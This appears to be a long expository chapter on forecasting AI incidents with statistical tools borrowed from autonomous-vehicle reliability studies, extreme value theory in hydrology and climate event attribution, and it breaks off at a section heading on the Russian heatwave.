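California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or a person had to take over for safety. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied 479 disengagements from four companies over two years. They modelled each car's disengagement rate as a baseline rate that changes over time, multiplied by the car's daily mileage. The data had no covariates for software, speed or type of street, so the model could account for changes other than mileage only through the baseline rate.

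They concluded that reliability improved overall. Waymo's rate fell from near 0.1 per thousand miles to about 0.05, Cruise's fell from 0.2 to about the same level, and Zoox's stayed flat. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, later fitted a simpler model to the same data, using each company's monthly totals with log miles as the offset. The intervals in the table are based on their quasi-Poisson standard errors.

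| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo's monthly counts had twice the variance expected from a Poisson process. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variance, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's decline from no change, and they advised continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. Yili Hong worked on both papers.

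The extra variation doesn't seem to come from differences between individual cars. When Hong and colleagues tested for such differences, known as frailty, they found almost none between vehicles of the same company once they accounted for mileage. If event rates vary by month but not by car, the cause probably affects the whole fleet at once, as a software update or a move to busier streets would. A hundred cars running the same software are then far from a hundred independent tests, and the same must be true of a million conversations with one version of a chatbot.

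Pony AI's steep improvement is also somewhat suspect. In the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that had driven very little, which produced a starting rate of 10 per thousand miles. Disengagements are also only a proxy for danger, because someone has to notice the problem. Cruise's disengagement rate improved by 7% a month, but in 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise ended driverless operations that October.

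### Reliability growth

Engineers expect failures to become rarer when a team keeps finding faults and fixing them. The classic description of this is a power law. After exposure *t*, the expected total number of failures is

M(t) = a t^b, with a failure rate of a b t^(b−1)

If *b* is 1, the rate is constant, and if *b* is below 1, it falls. With a hypothetical *b* of 0.6, every doubling of exposure cuts the rate by 24%, so a chatbot that had 100 incidents in its first 10 million conversations would have about 52 in the next 10 million. The rate may fall because users run into the most common faults first, so developers fix those first and the remaining faults come up less often.

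Other growth curves fit past data about as well but give very different forecasts. Hong and colleagues tried three. In the Musa–Okumoto curve, the failure rate keeps falling, but more and more slowly. In the Gompertz and Weibull curves, a car that drives a steady distance each day has only a limited number of failures, however long it runs. For Waymo, the Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto curves had almost the same AIC (2769.70 and 2769.78), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower being better. The fitted Gompertz rate is 0.056 per thousand miles at the end of the study and about 0.011 two years later. A Musa–Okumoto curve that fell from 0.1 to 0.056 during the study would still be near 0.04 two years later, more than three times as high. A flexible curve had a lower AIC than both (2756), so the true rate probably moved in ways that no smooth growth curve describes.

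All these curves also assume that the system stays essentially the same apart from the repairs. A new AI model is closer to a replacement than to a repair, and it may have faults its predecessor didn't. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each retraining or policy change as a repair with its own version number and comparing failures before and after it. This works for accidents but less well for misuse, because people look for new weaknesses as soon as a developer has fixed the old ones.

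### Copycat misuse

A successful misuse of AI can make the next one more likely, for instance when a scammer's method spreads through a forum. Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, add this to the rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ e^(−δ(t − tᵢ)), summed over past incidents at times tᵢ

Spontaneous incidents occur at rate μ. Every incident raises the rate by κ, and this increase decays at rate δ. An incident directly triggers *n* = κ/δ others on average, and if *n* is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − *n*). With 10 spontaneous incidents a month, the total is 20 a month if *n* = 0.5 and 50 if *n* = 0.8. A modest change in how readily people copy each other can therefore change the total substantially, even if use and capability stay the same.

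Fenglian Pan and five co-authors fitted a related model to data from a driving simulator in 2024. They injected errors into a car's object detection and localisation modules, and their model let an error in one module raise the error rate of the others. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted worse. The experimenters knew which errors they had injected, but in a public database it is hard to tell copying from a shared cause. A dozen fake videos in one month could be imitations of the first, or an election could have prompted all of them. Imitation would justify a higher forecast for the following month, but an election that is over would not. Editors also produce this pattern when they search for similar cases, as Atherton did for Kosovo.

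### Crash rates against human drivers

Crash studies have better data than almost any other work on AI incidents, but even they had to account for differences in reporting. Companies must report tiny scrapes by automated vehicles, while human drivers often don't report more serious crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, read the descriptions of 977 incidents from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They kept 736 cases on public roads with the automation in use, and judged 22% of those to be reportable or possibly reportable. This amounts to lowering the reporting probability for robotaxis to match that for human drivers.

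Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo counts crashes with injuries, which are harder to overlook, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

| Outcome | Miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.63) | 4.06 |
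| Any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271 million | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271 million | about 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |

The last two counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals assume independent crashes. In the institute's study, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, were also lower for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in these places, although they all rely on mileage from the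 company.

Forecasting the crash rate in a new city is harder. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. The overall rate also depends on the kind of driving, since Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers but 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each. This is reasonable for judging past safety, but a forecaster would want the rate for the current version.

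Few other operators publish mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates exposure from the crashes themselves, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. A car that drives more will be hit from behind more often, whatever its own faults, so the number of times other drivers hit it can stand in for its miles. Among human drivers, there is one striking car for every struck car. Jang found that driverless vehicles struck others 0.12 times for each time they were struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23.

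The method fails if automation changes how often others hit the car. Abrupt braking could make such crashes more common, which would make driverless cars look safer than they are. In the institute's data, however, human drivers ran into Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than into each other, though the interval just includes no difference. If that difference is real, the method overstates how often Waymo's cars hit others. An equivalent for chatbots would need some event that grows with use and is unrelated to safety, such as requests to reset a password.

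### Working back to the hazard rate

Most AI systems have neither mileage nor compulsory reports, but rough estimates of use and reporting can still change the reading of a count. Take the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database from 2024 to 2025, and suppose that use tripled and the reporting probability rose by half. Those two figures are invented. Since the count is exposure times hazard times reporting,

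hazard ratio = 1.55 / (3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.34

Incidents per use would have fallen by about two thirds while the count rose. If use had grown by only 30% and reporting had stayed the same, the hazard rate would have risen by 19%.

The 2026 forecast depends on how use, reporting and the hazard rate change. If use doubles and reporting stays level, a steady hazard rate would raise the incident count from 362 to 724. If the hazard rate instead falls to 0.34 of its value again, the count would drop to about 250. A base-rate forecast of 362 lies between these two results, and someone who prefers base rates could fairly object that the model only replaces one uncertain number with separate estimates of three uncertain factors.

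### Why a few annual counts cannot separate the drivers

The main difficulty with covariates is that capability, use, safeguards and reporting all rise in the same years. This makes their effects hard to separate, because a regression estimates the effect of one covariate from times when it changed and the others didn't.

The example above shows how bad this can be. Suppose capability rose by 10 points on some index in the year when use tripled. After accounting for use, recorded incidents per use were 0.52 of their former level. Here are two explanations of that number:

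- Reporting and safeguards did not change, and more capable models make fewer mistakes. Each point of capability then lowers the hazard rate by about 6%.
- Reporting rose by half, and new safeguards removed 75% of the hazard. Capability must then have worked in the opposite direction, with each point raising the hazard rate by about 3%.

The two explanations fit the counts equally well, but only one implies that capability is dangerous. More years of data will not help tell them apart if all the covariates keep growing at a steady pace. If their growth varies slightly, more data will help, but slowly. When capability has a correlation of 0.99 with another covariate, the variance of its estimated effect is about 50 times what it would be with no correlation, so the interval is about seven times as wide.

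For forecasting, this matters only when the drivers stop moving together. While they do move together, both explanations imply the same forecast as a simple trend per unit of use, so the capability index adds nothing. But if capability rises by 20 points next year, developers add no new safeguards and reporting is unchanged, the hazard rate falls to 0.27 of its present level under the first explanation and nearly doubles under the second. A covariate model is supposed to be most useful in such a year, but we cannot tell from three annual counts which version of the model is right.

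### Ways of separating them

Counting incidents by month turns three years of data into 36 observations instead of three. This helps separate the causes of a change in incidents if those causes shift at different times within a year, as when a company releases a model in March and adds a filter in June. If use and reporting both grow steadily, monthly counts separate their effects no better than annual counts do. Incidents also cluster, so 36 monthly counts carry less information than 36 independent ones would.

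Comparing systems or countries is more promising. A model with a separate baseline for each month, like the Cox model, removes the effect of anything that affects all systems equally, so it is estimated from differences between systems in the same month. If the more capable chatbots have fewer incidents per conversation in the same month, general growth in reporting can't be the reason. But reporting may also differ between systems. The best-known chatbots tend to be among the most capable, and journalists write about them more.

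Releases at different times in different countries offer a sharper comparison. Say that a tool arrives in one country and recorded incidents there rise from 40 to 90 over the following months, while in a similar country without the tool they rise from 30 to 45. The first count grew by a factor of 2.25 and the second by 1.5, so dividing the two would attribute a factor of 1.5 to the release. This assumes that both countries would have had the same growth without the release and that the tool's effects stay within borders, though fake videos and phone scams cross them. The counts are also small, so even if the incidents were independent, the 95% interval for the release's effect would run from about 0.8 to 2.7.

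Forecasters can also express outside knowledge as prior distributions. In the earlier example, suppose company statements and surveys support threefold growth in use and 50% growth in reporting, with a 95% probability that each growth factor is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. If the counts are Poisson, the hazard ratio of 0.34 then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.61, so a fall is clear. With the heavy clustering from earlier sections (*r* = 10), the interval widens to about 0.12 to 0.98, and a fall is only just distinguishable from no change. Most of the information in the narrower interval came from the priors, so anyone who doubts the priors has little reason to accept the result.

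### Measures of capability

Several measures could serve as the capability covariate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For misuse incidents, a narrower test of hacking or persuasion might be more relevant than a general index.

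Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the rate of incidents per use changes with any of these. The deepfake model uses tool popularity and search traffic, and the vehicle models use time, place and miles. One obstacle is that there is only one best score at any given date, and it mostly rises, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes over time. Scores for individual models would be better, because models of very different ability are in use on the same day. Many incidents also involve old or cheap models, for which the best score at the time is the wrong covariate.

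Capability may also affect different kinds of incident differently. A more capable model may invent fewer court cases but be better at breaking into computers. Pooling these two kinds of incident would average effects with opposite signs, and the average would change whenever the mix of incidents did. Separate regressions avoid this, but each has fewer events.

Scores for individual models are useful in a regression of incident rates only with figures for how much people use each model, and developers rarely publish those. Even Anthropic's review of its hacking tests did not include the number of runs per model, so it cannot support such a regression. Pan and colleagues would like public records of agent failures to include hours of work or numbers of tool calls, along with the software version, tools and permissions. Those records would still omit some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite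 a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents because automated monitors had not reported them. A developer with a complete log of use would still have to estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

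## How climate science estimates extremes that are trending

Insurers and regulators want to know how severe the worst AI incidents will be as well as how many to expect. Incident counts don't measure severity, because a scam that took one family's savings and a fraud that caused a bank to fail each count as one incident. Hydrologists have long estimated the size of rare floods from records that contain few or none of them, and more recently they have had to do so while the climate changes.

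### The end of the fixed hundred-year flood

A hundred-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. Engineers estimate its size from past measurements and design dams, bridges and drains to withstand it. The traditional calculation assumes that flood risk is stationary, meaning that the chance of exceeding that size will still be 1% in fifty years.

In 2008, seven water and climate scientists declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Milly, Betancourt and colleagues explained what they had meant in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). Hydrologists had always adjusted their models for dams, drained land and growing cities. Those changes affect one river basin at a time, and engineers can check their methods against other basins. Greenhouse warming affects every basin, including undeveloped ones, so no unaffected basin is left for comparison.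 Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so rainfall and evaporation must change, even if nobody knows exactly how a particular river will respond.

Milly and colleagues base their argument more on physics than on flood records. They accept that the change may so far be indistinguishable from natural variation. But a dam lasts for decades, the warming is increasing, and an engineer who waits for statistical proof may recognize a real trend too late. Their critics reply that extra parameters make estimates less certain and that slow natural swings can look like trends. Milly and colleagues concede the first point and say nobody has yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

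Engineering practice is changing slowly. Many parts of the United States still rely on decades-old rainfall data, according to the Daily Herald. Atlas 15, the weather and ocean agency NOAA's next set of national rainfall estimates, will use nonstationary statistics. A pilot for Montana had two volumes, one with historical data and observed trends and the other with climate-model projections of future rainfall. Slides by Smith (2025) describe a national release with only one volume, covering present-day rainfall. The Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months after the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered a review.

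### The largest event of each year

The oldest method divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest event in each. These are the block maxima. Averages of many independent values tend toward a normal distribution, and there is a similar result for maxima. For a wide range of underlying distributions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The probability that a year's largest event is no bigger than *x* is

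F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ sets where the distribution sits, so raising it by 10 makes every year's maximum 10 units larger. The scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail, meaning how quickly larger and larger events become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If ξ is zero, the formula reduces to the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and events several times larger than anything on record remain possible. Some hydrologists, including Shin, Shin and Park (2025), in *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments*, reverse the sign of ξ, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses.

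The table shows flood sizes for four invented rivers that all have a location of 100 and a scale of 20 cubic metres per second.

| Shape ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 140 | 174 | 200 |
| 0 | 145 | 192 | 238 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 217 | 299 |
| 0.3 | 164 | 298 | 563 |

These rivers would look almost the same in a ten-year record, but their thousand-year floods differ by a factor of nearly three. The shape parameter matters most for the rarest events, and it is also the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. Ragno, AghaKouchak and colleagues (2019), in *A generalized framework for process-informed nonstationary extreme value analysis*, note that it is hard to estimate even when nothing is changing, especially from short records.

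### Every event above a threshold

Block maxima waste data. If a river has three enormous floods in one year, the method keeps only the largest, and in a dry year it keeps a peak that was hardly a flood. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every independent event above some level *u*. Hydrologists count a week of high water after one storm as a single flood and keep only its peak.

If *u* is high enough, the amounts by which events exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an event above *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is

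P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where *s* is a scale parameter. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution for that river's annual maxima. The choice of threshold is a compromise. With a high threshold, few events are left to fit. With a low one, most of the data are ordinary events that say little about the tail, and the estimate is biased. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) discusses the same bias in a method for training software agents to avoid rare, very large losses.

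If *m* events a year exceed the threshold, the expected number a year above a higher level *x* is

m × (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)

The first factor is a rate, which a forecaster can model with the exposure and covariates from the previous section. The second depends only on how large the events are. A forecaster can therefore let the number of incidents grow without assuming that incidents become more severe.

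### Letting the distribution move

To allow for a changing climate, hydrologists let the parameters depend on a covariate. A common choice is a location that shifts in a straight line:

μ = μ₀ + μ₁ × temperature

The model then has four parameters to estimate instead of three. The scale can change too, usually with the trend applied to its logarithm so that the scale stays positive. Most models keep the shape ξ constant, because the record is barely enough to estimate a single value of ξ, let alone a trend in it.

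The river with ξ = 0 has a hundred-year flood of 192. If its location parameter rose by 10, or half the scale parameter, for each degree of warming, one degree would raise the annual chance of exceeding 192 by nearly two thirds, from 1% to 1.6%. The old hundred-year flood would then be a 61-year flood.

The simplest covariate is the calendar year, but the year itself does not cause extremes to change. Suppose the location rose by 10 over the past fifty years while the region warmed by one degree. A trend of 0.2 per year and a trend of 10 per degree may fit that record equally well. If the region warms by two degrees over the next fifty years, the first model predicts a further rise of 10 and the second a rise of 20. A flood with a 1% annual chance today would then have a 1.6% annual chance under the first model and 2.7% under the second.

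A physical covariate also lets a forecaster use outside knowledge. Ragno and colleagues relate river floods to urban growth, and extreme temperatures to carbon dioxide emissions. They note that physical limits can rule out absurd extrapolations. They also repeat an older distinction between trends with a physical explanation and purely statistical trends, which may be part of a slow oscillation. The forecaster must still predict the covariate, as with mileage for robotaxis.

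There is still no general theory of nonstationary extremes, as Mentaschi, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *The transformed-stationary approach*, and no general rule for choosing how a distribution's parameters should change over time. Analysts usually try several forms and pick one that fits well with few parameters. Cutting the record into shorter, roughly stationary pieces avoids that choice, but each piece has fewer events, so estimates of the rarest ones become less certain. Mentaschi and colleagues prefer to subtract the slow trend from the whole series, divide by its slowly changing standard deviation, fit an ordinary GEV distribution to the result and then reverse the transformation. This method uses all the data, but it is valid only if the rescaled series is stationary.

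The estimates also depend on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, finds the parameters that make the data most probable. Shin and colleagues warn that it can be too sensitive to large values near the end of the record, and they propose a more robust method based on weighted combinations of the ordered data. This sensitivity would also be a problem for AI incidents, because a single enormous loss in the latest year could look like a steep trend.

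### Return periods when the probability changes

In a stationary climate, a "hundred-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 100 years, and the expected number in 100 years is one. Once the probability changes from year to year, these three definitions are no longer equivalent.

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities of exceeding some fixed level in each coming year, and assume that years are independent. The expected waiting time, counting the year of the event itself, is

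T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

Each term is the probability of getting that far without an event. The expected-number definition instead takes the return period to be the number of years in which the probabilities add up to one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T = 1

The third measure is the risk over a planning period of *n* years, such as the life of a bridge or the term of an insurance contract:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

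Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening this year. The table compares three cases, in which that chance stays fixed, grows by 20% a year, or grows at that rate only until year five.

| | Fixed at 1% | Grows 20% a year | Growth stops at year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over ten years | 9.6% | 23% | 16% |
| Expected waiting time | 100 years | 14.5 years | 50 years |
| Years until the expected number is one | 100 | about 17 | 50 |

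With continued growth, the ten-year risk is more than twice the stationary figure, even though this year's probability is the same. The waiting time is much more sensitive than the ten-year risk to how long the growth lasts, because it depends on probabilities many years ahead, when the forecaster knows least. If growth stops at year five, the ten-year risk falls by less than a third, but the waiting time more than triples. Few people would trust a fifteen-year extrapolation for AI, so the risk over a stated short period is more useful.

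Engineers can also choose an acceptable risk and solve for the size of the event. To have a 5% chance of failing over fifty years, a structure needs an annual failure probability of about 0.1% if nothing changes, so it must withstand roughly the thousand-year flood. If the probability of large floods is rising, it must withstand a flood larger than today's thousand-year flood.

The sum for the expected waiting time can need anywhere from tens to thousands of terms. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, offer a shortcut for processes that change slowly:

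T(x, t) = Δτ / (1 − F(x, t))

Here Δτ is the length of a block, usually one year, and F(x, t) is the GEV distribution with its parameters at time *t*. The formula is the old return period recalculated with current parameters. Calvani and Perona call a process weakly nonstationary if the result changes only slightly per year. From this condition they derive the largest parameter trends for which the formula is acceptable. For the best parameters they tested, it differed from the full sum by about 5%.

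The condition is strict. If an event has a 10% annual chance that grows by 0.5% a year, the shortcut gives a return period of 10 years and the full sum gives about 9.6. In the example with 20% growth, the shortcut gives 100 years now and 83 a year later, while the true expected wait is 14.5 years. That one-year drop is far larger than the condition allows. Most AI hazards that worry forecasters probably change too quickly for the shortcut, but the condition is still a useful test of whether quoting a return period makes sense.

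### Measuring the size of an AI incident

To apply these methods to AI, forecasters need a number for the size of each incident. They could use money lost, people affected or computer systems compromised, but these measures rank incidents differently. Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users would rank high by people affected and probably low by money lost, while a single fraudulent transfer could do the reverse. Flood researchers don't have this problem because they can compare any two floods on a river by height. For AI, analysing one kind of harm at a time, such as dollar losses from AI-assisted fraud, is therefore safer than inventing a score that covers everything.

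The threshold method suits AI incidents better than annual maxima. The AI Incident Database opened roughly six years ago, so there would be six annual maxima for fitting a model with four parameters. A threshold of, say, $1 million in losses could provide dozens of events. It might also reduce the effect of changes in reporting, since journalists and courts are more likely to notice a large loss than a small one. Some victims keep large losses secret, though, and early estimates of a loss are often wrong.

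Annual maxima would also rise if incidents became either more frequent or more severe, without showing which had changed. If sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the typical largest of *n* events grows roughly as *n* to the power ξ, where ξ measures how heavy the tail is. With ξ = 0.5, four times as many incidents would double the typical worst loss of the year, even if the average incident stayed the same size. A record loss is therefore weak evidence that AI incidents are becoming more severe.

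Related AI incidents need to be grouped as carefully as hydrologists group flood records. When the question is about total damage, losses at forty companies from one flawed model in one week should count as a single event. Recording them separately would hide how much damage one failure can do.

### Extreme value theory and catastrophic AI risk

A few researchers have begun to apply this theory to catastrophic AI risk, so far without incident data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect very large losses to sudden changes in how a system behaves. In the model, a control parameter α varies at random. The loss is zero while α is below a critical value, and the system moves to a harmful state when α exceeds it. The main theorem equates the probability of a very large loss with the probability that α exceeds the critical value by some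 margin, which shrinks to zero as the loss grows. Limiting how often α crosses the critical value would then be much the same as limiting the risk of catastrophe.

The paper's worked example contradicts the theorem. In the example, the harmful state grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so crossing it slightly causes a small loss. A larger loss requires a larger margin, which means the margin grows with the loss instead of shrinking. The probability of crossing is then only an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and it may be far too high. If α follows a normal distribution, losses in the example have no heavy tail. They have one only if α itself does.

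Perrier also doesn't define what α measures. It could be computing power, the intensity of attacks or how independently a system acts, and without a definition nobody can estimate its distribution or locate the critical value. The practical advice to find such parameters and keep them well below their critical values doesn't depend on the theorem, because in this model losses occur only when a parameter crosses its critical value.

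Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking robots with AI-driven ones. No failure data exist yet for the new robots, so the model uses the old robots' distribution of picking times. With a small probability ε, it instead draws from a generalized Pareto distribution for rare, extreme failures. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ by judgement, and the warehouse revises them as it collects data.

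This is a reasonable way to start as long as the output isn't treated as a measurement, because nearly all of the estimated risk of a very long delay comes from the two numbers that the experts guessed. If ε is 0.1%, it takes about 50,000 picks to observe 50 extreme failures. A busy warehouse could reach that total fairly soon, but there may never be 50 catastrophic AI incidents to learn from.

Even 50 events would leave the shape parameter, ξ, uncertain. When an analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to *n* independent events by maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n. With 50 events and an estimate of 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 1.24. Losses have a finite average and variance at the bottom of that range, but at the top the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past losses keeps jumping as larger ones arrive. Narrowing the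 interval to 0.1 on either side would take nearly 1,200 events.

### How AI incidents differ from floods

More data would not fix every problem because, unlike floods, people who misuse AI adapt to defences. If banks block large transfers, for example, fraudsters may switch to many small ones, which would change the distribution of losses.

AI forecasters also lack a driver of change that they understand as well as climate scientists understand greenhouse warming. Climate scientists know from physics that each degree of warming lets air hold about 7% more water vapour, so they have an idea of how extreme rainfall should change before they look at any rain gauge. No comparable law connects a model's score on a capability index to the size of the losses it might cause. For some kinds of incident, it is uncertain whether greater capability would make losses larger or smaller, just as it is for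 incident rates. Milly and colleagues argued that theory justifies expecting a trend in rivers before the data show one. That argument is weaker for AI because, although there are good reasons to expect the risk to change, there is much less agreement on how.

The worst incidents may also come from a process that isn't in the record. If a river has only flooded from melting snow, its flood record can't show what a hurricane would do to it. Similarly, losses from cloned-voice scams might support an estimate of the largest such scam in the next few years, but not of the harm from an AI system that escapes its operators' control, even though the mathematics would produce a number for both.

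Despite these problems, the method is useful for what-if estimates because the forecaster must state each assumption separately. As an invented example, suppose that 20 AI-assisted frauds a year each cause a loss above $1 million, and that *s* is also $1 million. The table gives the chance of at least one loss above $100 million within a year, for two shapes that a forecaster could not reliably tell apart from 50 past losses.

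| Assumption | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 0.8% | 18% |
| Twice as many incidents | 1.6% | 33% |
| Scale *s* doubles | 3.0% | 33% |
| Both | 5.9% | 55% |

The choice of shape matters more than either change. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 increases the expected number of such losses more than twentyfold under present conditions, while doubling both the number of incidents and the scale increases it about fourfold or eightfold, depending on ξ. Comparisons within a column are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, though they also depend somewhat on the shape. Doubling the scale leads to about as many such losses as doubling the number of incidents when ξ = 1, but nearly twice as many when ξ = 0.5.

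Suppose an insurer accepts a 5% chance of such a loss each year. If ξ is 1, the risk is already too high. If ξ is 0.5, it becomes too high only when both the number of incidents and the scale double. This insurer would learn more from better data on the largest past losses, perhaps from similar frauds committed without AI, than from a better forecast of the number of incidents.

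## How much a change has altered the risk: attribution

A regulator deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know how much harm the model adds, which is different from the total harm that will occur. A city with a thousand phone scams this year might have had nine hundred without voice cloning. Climate scientists have worked on the same kind of question for two decades, asking how much more likely greenhouse warming has made a heatwave or flood. They call this work attribution.

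The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it can also be easier to estimate than either risk alone, because an unknown reporting probability cancels out if it is the same in both cases.

### The probability ratio and the attributable fraction

Scientists long considered it impossible to attribute a single extreme event to climate change (*Attribution of weather and climate events*). In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen, writing in *Nature* about legal liability for climate damage, proposed that they instead estimate how much human influence had changed the chance of such an event. A year later Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Allen applied the idea to Europe's 2003 heatwave and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer hotter than any in the earlier record.

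Let p₁ be the probability of the event in the world as it is, and p₀ its probability in a world without the change. The probability ratio is

PR = p₁ / p₀

and the fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/PR

A ratio of 2 gives a fraction of 50%, and a ratio of 5 gives 80%. If the change never prevents an event, the fraction is the share of today's events that would not have happened without the change.

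A ratio below 1 means the change has made the event rarer. For a cold winter like Peru's in 2013, one study estimated the ratio at 0.08, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.21. The attributable fraction is then −11.5, which is meaningless, so it is better to quote the ratio.

Neither measure shows how common the event is. A fivefold increase adds four in a billion to a risk of one in a billion, but 40 percentage points to a risk of 10%. Anyone weighing the drawbacks of a restriction also needs the difference, p₁ − p₀.

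### How climate scientists estimate the ratio

World Weather Attribution, a group that often publishes within weeks of a disaster, set out its procedure in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020). The core of the procedure has five parts.

**Defining the event.** No two storms are identical, so researchers define a class of events at least as severe as the one that happened, measured by a single number. For the August 2016 flood in Louisiana, they used the highest three-day rainfall at a weather station on the central US Gulf Coast. The definition affects the result. For example, averaging temperature over a larger area smooths out local weather, so the trend stands out more and the probability ratio rises.

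**Fitting the observed trend.** The researchers fit an extreme value distribution whose parameters depend on global temperature, as in the previous section, and evaluate it for today's climate and the climate of about 1900. To need less data, they assume that warming shifts the distribution of temperatures without changing its shape and stretches the distribution of rainfall. The Louisiana study used 19 stations with at least 80 years of data each. The rainfall had a return period of about 500 years, and warming had made it 2.8 times as likely (95% interval 1.7 to 3.8).

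**Testing the climate models.** A trend in the observations could have a cause other than global warming. In India, for example, air pollution and irrigation affect heat about as much as global warming does. The researchers need models to separate the causes, and they start with many because many fail the tests. A model that divides the world into squares 200 kilometres wide can't represent a tropical cyclone. Others get the seasons or the frequency of extremes wrong.

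Researchers use the models that pass to simulate the climate with and without human emissions, often hundreds of times, and count how often the event occurs in each case.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the results from observations and models. If the models disagree by more than chance would explain, the researchers widen the uncertainty. In a study of flooding in Bangladesh, they widened the uncertainty for rainfall by a factor of 3.89.

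The ratio can be extremely sensitive to the fitted tail. In 2018 the Dutch town of De Bilt broke its record for daily mean temperature by 1.6°C. The new record was above the upper limit of the distribution fitted for 1900, so p₀ was zero and the ratio was infinite. Philip and colleagues prefer to say that such heat was extremely unlikely around 1900.

### Why a small shift can multiply a rare event

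Suppose the chance of exceeding a high level *x* falls off exponentially:

P(X > x) = e^(−(x − μ)/σ)

If the location μ rises by an amount δ, the new probability divided by the old one is

PR = e^(δ/σ)

The level *x* cancels out, so moving the location by one scale unit (δ = σ) multiplies the probability of every event in this tail by *e*, or about 2.7. An event with a 1% annual chance would then have a 2.7% chance, and the attributable fraction would be 63%.

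The ratio is constant only for an exponential tail. The table shows the ratio for the same shift with other tails, using one standard deviation as the unit for the normal distribution.

| Probability before the shift | Heavy tail (ξ = 0.5) | Exponential tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 2.7 | 18 |

If every loss grows by a fixed amount, the probability of the rarest losses rises by the largest factor when losses are normally distributed, but only slightly when the distribution has a heavy tail, even for a loss fifty times the usual size. Losses from AI incidents may well have heavy tails, so a ratio estimated from ordinary frauds shouldn't be applied to catastrophic ones without knowing how the distribution changed.

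### The dispute over the Russian heatwave

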